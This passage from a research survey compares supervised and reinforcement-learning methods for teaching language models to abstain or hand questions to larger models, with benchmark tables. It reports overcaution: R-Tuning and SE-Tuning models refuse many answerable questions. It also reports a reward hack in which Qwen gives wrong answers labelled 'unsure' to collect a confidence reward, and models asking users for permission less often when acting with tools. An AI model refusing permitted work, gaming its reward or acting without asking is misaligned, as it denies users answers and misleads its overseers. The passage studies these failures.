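R-Tuning also refused 87–99% of questions in three collections of unanswerable questions, which rest on false assumptions or invented concepts, while LLaMA-13B with ordinary fine-tuning refused 2–12%. A model that refused every question would score 100% on these collections. The version of R-Tuning with refusal targets declined about 90% of ordinary MMLU questions in one setting, so a general tendency to refuse could plausibly explain these results. Including similar but answerable questions would have tested this explanation.

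In their survey, Wen and colleagues contrast the claim that abstention is a meta-skill with a finding from an appendix by Feng and colleagues (2024) that supervised abstention training generalised poorly to other domains and other language models. Wen and colleagues consider the question unresolved and suggest training on more varied domains and ways of abstaining.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* provides the closest comparison of SFT and RL. An and Xu trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ParaRel alone, using their own method, FISCORE, as well as a supervised method, SE-Tuning, and an RL method, GRPO-SE. SE-Tuning and GRPO-SE both use semantic entropy to decide which questions the model should treat as uncertain.

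An and Xu call a question *known* if the starting model answered it correctly. They calculate one F1 score for correctly answering known questions and another for abstaining on unknown ones, then take the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows this combined score on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Llama, SFT | Llama, RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, as in training | 76.6 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
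| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 65.0 | 45.4 | 72.0 |
| Natural Questions | 40.0 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| SciQ | 31.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |

Neither RL nor SFT was consistently better on ParaRel, but RL scored higher in all six comparisons on the unseen datasets, by an average of about 16 points. This is the best evidence so far that RL transfers better than SFT in abstention training. R-Tuning, like SE-Tuning, transferred poorly, and Llama's score fell from 79.0 on ParaRel to 49.5 on TriviaQA.

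The supervised models mostly failed by abstaining too often. Llama originally answered 65.3% of SciQ questions correctly, but only 9.2% after SE-Tuning, compared with 46.4% after GRPO-SE. After SE-Tuning, its F1 for abstaining was 50.4. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 2 × 34.7/(100 + 34.7), or 51.5, so the SE-Tuned model's abstentions show no useful knowledge of which questions it could answer.

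Without further training, Llama scored 53.0 on Natural Questions and 54.5 on SciQ when its prompt included examples of refusals. Both scores were higher than with any of the three supervised methods An and Xu tested.

FISCORE, which rewards the model for matching its stated confidence to the agreement between its sampled answers, had the highest combined score on every unseen dataset. With FISCORE, Llama scored 70.8 on TriviaQA and Qwen scored 81.1. FISCORE and GRPO-SE use the same RL algorithm, so the choice of reward also affects transfer. An and Xu also had to reward correct answers. Without that reward, Qwen learned to give wrong answers that its other samples did not support and mark them "unsure" to earn the confidence reward.

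These results depend on one narrow training set of simple facts. SFT on several kinds of questions might transfer better, as the meta-skill claim predicts, but An and Xu did not compare the methods in that setting. They also did not shuffle decisions or use an independent model, so RL's advantage could come from better estimates of general difficulty.

### Generalisation outside self-assessment

Research on other tasks supports the expectation that RL would transfer better. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a task in which a model navigates from street images. They trained models on one version of the rules and tested them on another, and separately tested the effect of changing the images. RL with a reward for the final outcome generalised to the new rules and images, whereas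 SFT tended to fit the training version. In the card game, RL also made the model better at recognising what was in the images.

Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had already had SFT, and found that the model needed SFT to produce outputs in a stable format. They therefore compared adding RL after SFT with using SFT alone. Their tasks also require the model to act correctly under changed rules, which is different from the self-assessment needed to predict whether it will succeed. A model could adapt well to a new card game and still be unable to predict which hands it will get wrong.

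A later paper on vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts the generalisation gap between RL and SFT but looks for its cause in the training data. It proposes filtering the SFT examples to improve generalisation. It also cites evidence that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can match or exceed RL in some cases, including reasoning in relatively small models.

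If the data explanation holds for self-assessment, better-chosen training examples should close much of the gap between SFT and RL. Yang and colleagues gave SFT the same examples as RL's warm-up, and this closed only part of the gap, though their test questions came from the same subjects as the training questions.

Training a student model to copy a stronger teacher is less promising for abstention and delegation than for ordinary reasoning. The teacher's correct solutions are still correct when the student learns them, but its judgments about which problems it can solve may be wrong for the student. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on another model's labels, it gave far fewer correct answers and refused more questions needlessly. A developer could still use a teacher's solutions to improve the student's problem-solving, but would then have to measure the student's own success rates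 to decide which questions to label for delegation.

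## Hand-off in working systems

A model that abstains only has to estimate its own chance of being right, but one that delegates should also consider how likely the helper is to succeed and what the call costs. The 80% rule in the phone example simplified this by assuming that the larger model has a 10% chance of error on every question. In practice that chance varies, and questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too.

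### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, a wrong answer earns −*L* and a call to the helper costs *k*. If the model is right with probability *p* and the helper with probability *h*, answering earns (1 + *L*)*p* − *L* on average and delegating earns (1 + *L*)*h* − *L* − *k*. Delegating is better than answering when

*h* − *p* > *k*/(1 + *L*).

It must also earn more than 0, or the model should abstain.

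For example, let *L* be 1 and *k* be 0.3, and take two questions that the model gets right 40% of the time. Answering either one earns −0.2 on average. The helper gets the first question right 90% of the time, so delegating it earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The helper gets the second right only 50% of the time, so delegating it earns −0.3, and abstaining is best. The model's own chance of success is the same for both questions, so no threshold on that chance alone can produce the right decision for both.

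Yang and colleagues show that a capability label is enough to decide when to delegate if the small model either always or never solves a given question, the helper always succeeds, and calls are free. The best policy is then to delegate exactly the questions the small model can't solve.

### Calling a large model for mathematics

Yang and colleagues trained RL policies on capability labels and tested them as routers between a small local model and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The table shows accuracy on 490 mathematics questions. Random hand-off makes the same number of calls as the trained policy, but on randomly selected questions.

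| System | Qwen3-1.7B as local model | Qwen3-4B as local model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Untrained model decides | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Random hand-off | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| RL policy decides | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Large model alone | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Calls made by the RL policy | 96 | 73 |

With the 1.7B model, learned hand-off produced about 65 more correct answers than the local model alone, or 0.68 per call, compared with 0.26 for random hand-off. Sending every question to the large model would have added 126 correct answers, so the learned policy achieved 52% of that gain with 20% of the calls. With the 4B model, learned hand-off added about 52 correct answers, or 0.71 per call, compared with 0.16 for random hand-off. Sending every question would have added 80, so the policy achieved 65% of that gain with 15% of the calls.

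Random hand-off is an easy baseline to beat on this test. Of the 490 questions, 90 come from AIME, the hardest of the three sources, and the policies made 96 and 73 calls to the large model. A router that sent it every AIME question might do nearly as well. The shuffling test showed that the policies also distinguish between questions from the same source, but the routing figures don't show how much of the improvement over random hand-off comes from that and how much from recognising AIME. The routing test also included no SFT model, so it shows that RL-trained decisions are useful but not whether they are more useful than supervised ones.

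Each decision took an average of only 0.53 seconds with the 1.7B model, which wrote about 305 tokens per decision, and 0.39 seconds with the 4B model. In three further settings, Yang and colleagues had the model give its decision before its reasons and found similar quality. A system using that format could stop generating as soon as the decision appeared.

### Putting the price of a call into the reward

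Any-correct labels overstate success on a single attempt, so in a second experiment Yang and colleagues replaced them with the expected result of each choice. The reward for solving was the local model's success rate, and the reward for delegating was the larger model's success rate minus a penalty λ for the call. They estimated both success rates from five attempts per question.

The local model was again Qwen3-1.7B, but the helper was Qwen3-32B and the questions were the science set, with 3,266 for training and 700 for testing. A separate policy was trained for each of four delegation penalties (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). With a penalty of 0.3, delegating earns a higher reward only if the helper succeeds in at least two more of its five attempts than the local model does.

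The small model failed on 49.1% of the science questions. This comprised 29.9% that the larger model could answer and 19.2% that neither model could. A router that perfectly predicted the small model's failures, but couldn't predict the larger model's, would therefore waste 39% of its calls. Better training on capability labels can't remove this limit on delegation based on self-assessment.

At equal delegation rates, the policies trained on expected results were more accurate than every practical baseline, but they stopped delegating altogether at the higher prices. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of training signal. When a call is worth its price on only a few questions, the policy learns to choose "solve" for almost every question, so the sampled decisions within most groups are identical.

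GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This may also weaken the price signal, because a question where the two choices differ by 0.1 in reward then counts as much as one where they differ by 0.9.

### Confidence tokens from supervised training

A policy trained at one price has to be retrained when the price changes. With a confidence score, the operator can move the threshold instead. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) trained such a score with supervised fine-tuning in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*. Their method, Self-REF, adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident".

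The base model first answers every training question. Chuang and colleagues then add the confident token to the end of each correct answer and the unconfident token to the end of each wrong one, and train the model on these texts. If the model answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training makes the unconfident token more likely after that answer. It doesn't make "Sydney" more likely, because the loss excludes the tokens of wrong answers. At run time, the score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of the two tokens. If the score is below the threshold, the system passes the question to a larger model.

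Chuang and colleagues routed questions from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to Llama3-70B-Instruct on MMLU, OpenbookQA, GSM8K and MedQA (medical board exam questions). They varied the threshold to send from 0% to 100% of questions to the larger model, in steps of 5%. For the same share of questions sent, Self-REF consistently gave higher accuracy than four other confidence scores. One of these was the answer's probability under a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning on the subject does not by itself explain the advantage.

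They also tested abstention by removing the correct option from half the questions in MMLU and OpenbookQA. Self-REF was better than the other scores at rejecting the altered questions, although its training data contained no such questions.

Chuang and colleagues designed Self-REF to preserve the model's accuracy at answering. It excludes wrong answers from the loss, and the correct answers it trains on are the model's own. Training on such answers raised mathematics accuracy in the trial by Xie and colleagues. Self-REF also uses LoRA, which kept the solver almost intact in Yang and colleagues' experiments. These are good reasons to expect little damage to accuracy, but they don't show how much Self-REF actually causes.

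The labels in Self-REF also stay accurate longer than capability labels, because a confidence token describes a written answer, and "Sydney" remains wrong even if the model changes. The trained model may still make kinds of mistakes that its examples didn't cover.

This advantage comes from judging a finished answer, so the small model has to write one even for the questions it hands over. Neither Self-REF nor the RL policies trained on capability labels account for the helper's skill. The two studies also used different models and questions, so their results can't show whether SFT or RL produces a better router.

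### Search as a stand-in for abstention

RL can also train a model to seek help from a tool. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2026) trains a model to search selectively by penalizing searches, and treats a search as a substitute for abstaining. The penalty is meant to make the model ask for help only when it can't answer alone.

The decision rule suggests that this works when a search almost always finds the answer, because a model that maximizes reward will then search whenever its own chance of success is low. But suppose its chance is 5% without a search and 15% with one, a correct answer earns 1, and each search subtracts 0.3. Searching then lowers the expected reward, so the model should answer unaided even though it will almost certainly be wrong. A developer who read the missing search as a sign of confidence would be mistaken. Yang and colleagues add that Gul and colleagues did not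 extensively test whether the model could still solve the same individual questions after training.

### Delegating single steps of a long task

A coding agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and only some of them may need a stronger model. In *EdgeWise*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to hand individual steps to a cloud model and then resume the task.

They first handed steps to the cloud model at random. When it took about 40% of the steps, results varied widely between runs, and some runs matched the cloud model working alone. In about 2,400 of these task records, success was most strongly associated with giving the cloud model the steps that write or edit code. The correlation was only 0.20, and it doesn't prove that handing over those steps caused the success.

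Training had two stages. In the SFT stage, the small model learned from 2,000 examples written by GPT-5.5, which also marked the steps it thought a smaller model would need to delegate. Shi and colleagues used these marks to teach the hand-off format, not its timing. The RL stage then rewarded finished tasks and discouraged unnecessary calls. With *C* calls, the reward for a successful task was

1 + 1/(1 + 0.1*C*),

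and the reward for a failed task was 0. A success without any calls earns 2, and one with ten calls earns 1.5.

This reward favours delegating more than a fixed penalty per call does. For a single decision, answering alone earns 2*p* on average and delegating earns about 1.91*h*, so delegating is better whenever *h* is more than 1.05 times *p*. With *p* at 5% and *h* at 15%, the model should call the helper, because a failed call carries no penalty.

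A reward for the whole task doesn't show which calls were useful, so Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge each step. They added reward for a decision to delegate if the model judged it correct, and subtracted reward for any decision it judged wrong.

The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for coding agents, with GPT-5.5 as the cloud model. The costs exclude computation on the local device.

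| System | Tasks completed at first attempt, % | Cloud cost, $ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 19.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 74.2 | 90.31 |
| Random hand-off | 66.3 | 74.34 |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B judges each step | 50.6 | 62.11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judges each step | 71.9 | 59.16 |
| SFT only | 57.3 | 53.22 |
| SFT, then RL without step reviews | 65.2 | 55.05 |
| SFT, then RL with step reviews | 71.9 | 56.96 |

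The full method completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5.5 alone at 63% of the cost. On SWE-ReBench, another coding benchmark, it completed slightly more (58.2% against 56.4%) at about half the cost. On Terminal-Bench, the RL-trained model cost little more to run than the SFT model and completed many more tasks, so it used its calls better, solved more steps itself, or both.

The step reviews account for nearly half of the gain in completion rate over SFT, but that is only six of the 89 tasks. The reviews also changed which steps the model delegated. With them, it made 5.8 calls per task, 43% of them for writing or editing code, compared with 9.0 calls and 29% without them.

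#### A stronger small model as a control

Improved coding ability and knowledge of the hand-off format do not fully explain the benefit of RL. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with ordinary GRPO on the same data and then taught it the hand-off format with SFT, without any reward for good delegation. This model could call GPT-5.5 but completed only 32.6% of the tasks, compared with 71.9% for the full method.

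The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the control also did much worse than the model with SFT alone, which had the same training in the hand-off format but no GRPO beforehand and completed 57.3% of the tasks. Ordinary GRPO may have trained the small model to work alone, so that it seldom called for help. Shi and colleagues don't report how many calls the control made, so the result can't show whether it called too rarely or at the wrong steps.

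The comparison between the two stages is also weak evidence about SFT in general. SFT relied on GPT-5.5's guesses about what a smaller model would need, and no one measured which steps Qwen3.5-9B could do. RL used both the results of the model's own attempts and reviews of its decisions. A fair supervised baseline would train on the model's own successful attempts and use the same reviewer to choose which steps to delegate.

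A developer can also leave the small model untrained and use an outside judge. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the system completed as many tasks as the fully trained model and cost about two dollars more. RL's practical benefit here is that the small model no longer needs the judge at run time.

*Uno-Orchestra* also uses SFT before RL. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to split a task into parts and assign each part to one of several larger models. The reward is between 0.9 and 1 for a correct result, depending on cost, and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so lowering the cost can't make up for a wrong result. The system averaged 77.0% across 13 benchmarks. The SFT stage used tasks that a teacher model had solved, whereas the RL stage used tasks that the teacher had failed. A difference between the stages could therefore be due to the tasks or the training method.

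### Expressed doubt and the decision to call

Some systems use the model's own statements of confidence or doubt to decide when to hand off. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested whether such statements lead to good decisions. They let a model with access to a tool reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model continued from there and chose whether to answer or call the tool.

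They tested nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on two sets of multi-step questions. Doubt led to a higher rate of tool calls than confidence did in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

The changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a changed decision as well targeted if the model switched to calling the tool on a question it had failed alone, or switched to answering directly on a question it had solved alone. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, and the median gain over random selection was only 2 percentage points. A share below half is unsurprising, because the models solved most questions unaided and 72% of the changes were from answering directly to calling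 the tool.

A low score on this test doesn't always mean that a model lacks self-knowledge. A model that followed every inserted sentence would by definition do no better than random selection, even if it could predict which questions it would fail. Not every score was low, either. On one task, Qwen3-4B's changes were 18.8 points better targeted than random selection. In 17 of the 18 combinations without an inserted sentence, the open models called the tool more often on questions they failed than on those they got right, though the median difference was only 5.6 points.

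Saxena and Upadhyay also offered the models a free expert that, according to the prompt, would return a correct worked answer. With *h* at 100% and *k* at 0, delegating is never worse than answering. The models still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, depending mostly on the task. Untrained models therefore don't reliably account for a helper's skill and price, even when the prompt states them.

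These results suggest a risk in SFT on written reasons. If doubtful wording tends to trigger a call, a model that learns to imitate such wording may delegate more often without getting better at choosing which questions to delegate. RL that scores the final decision could correct this, but Saxena and Upadhyay trained no models, so they did not compare the two methods.

### Asking in a test and asking at work

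An agent may also need to hand a decision to its user, for instance before it permanently deletes a file. In such cases it usually lacks permission rather than ability. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten released models on 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, the model saw a proposed action and judged whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. In the other, it received the task and a set of simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question.

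Every model asked the user less often when working with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0% and 6.7%.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause. When working with tools, the model did not see the proposed action, had to construct its own, and was told nothing about permission. In the judgement test, wording alone changed one model's rate of acting by 52.5 points across five equivalent versions of the question. Three of the models had balanced accuracy of at least 97.3% when Pochampally gave them an explicit written policy, so they were not simply bad at following rules.

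Pochampally did not compare SFT with RL either, but the gap matters for testing both. Yang and colleagues asked their models directly whether to solve or delegate each question, which resembles the judgement test. Shi and colleagues trained and tested their model while it was carrying out tasks. A policy that delegates well when asked about each question may delegate much less while working through a task, so developers should measure its hand-offs in the setting where they will use it.
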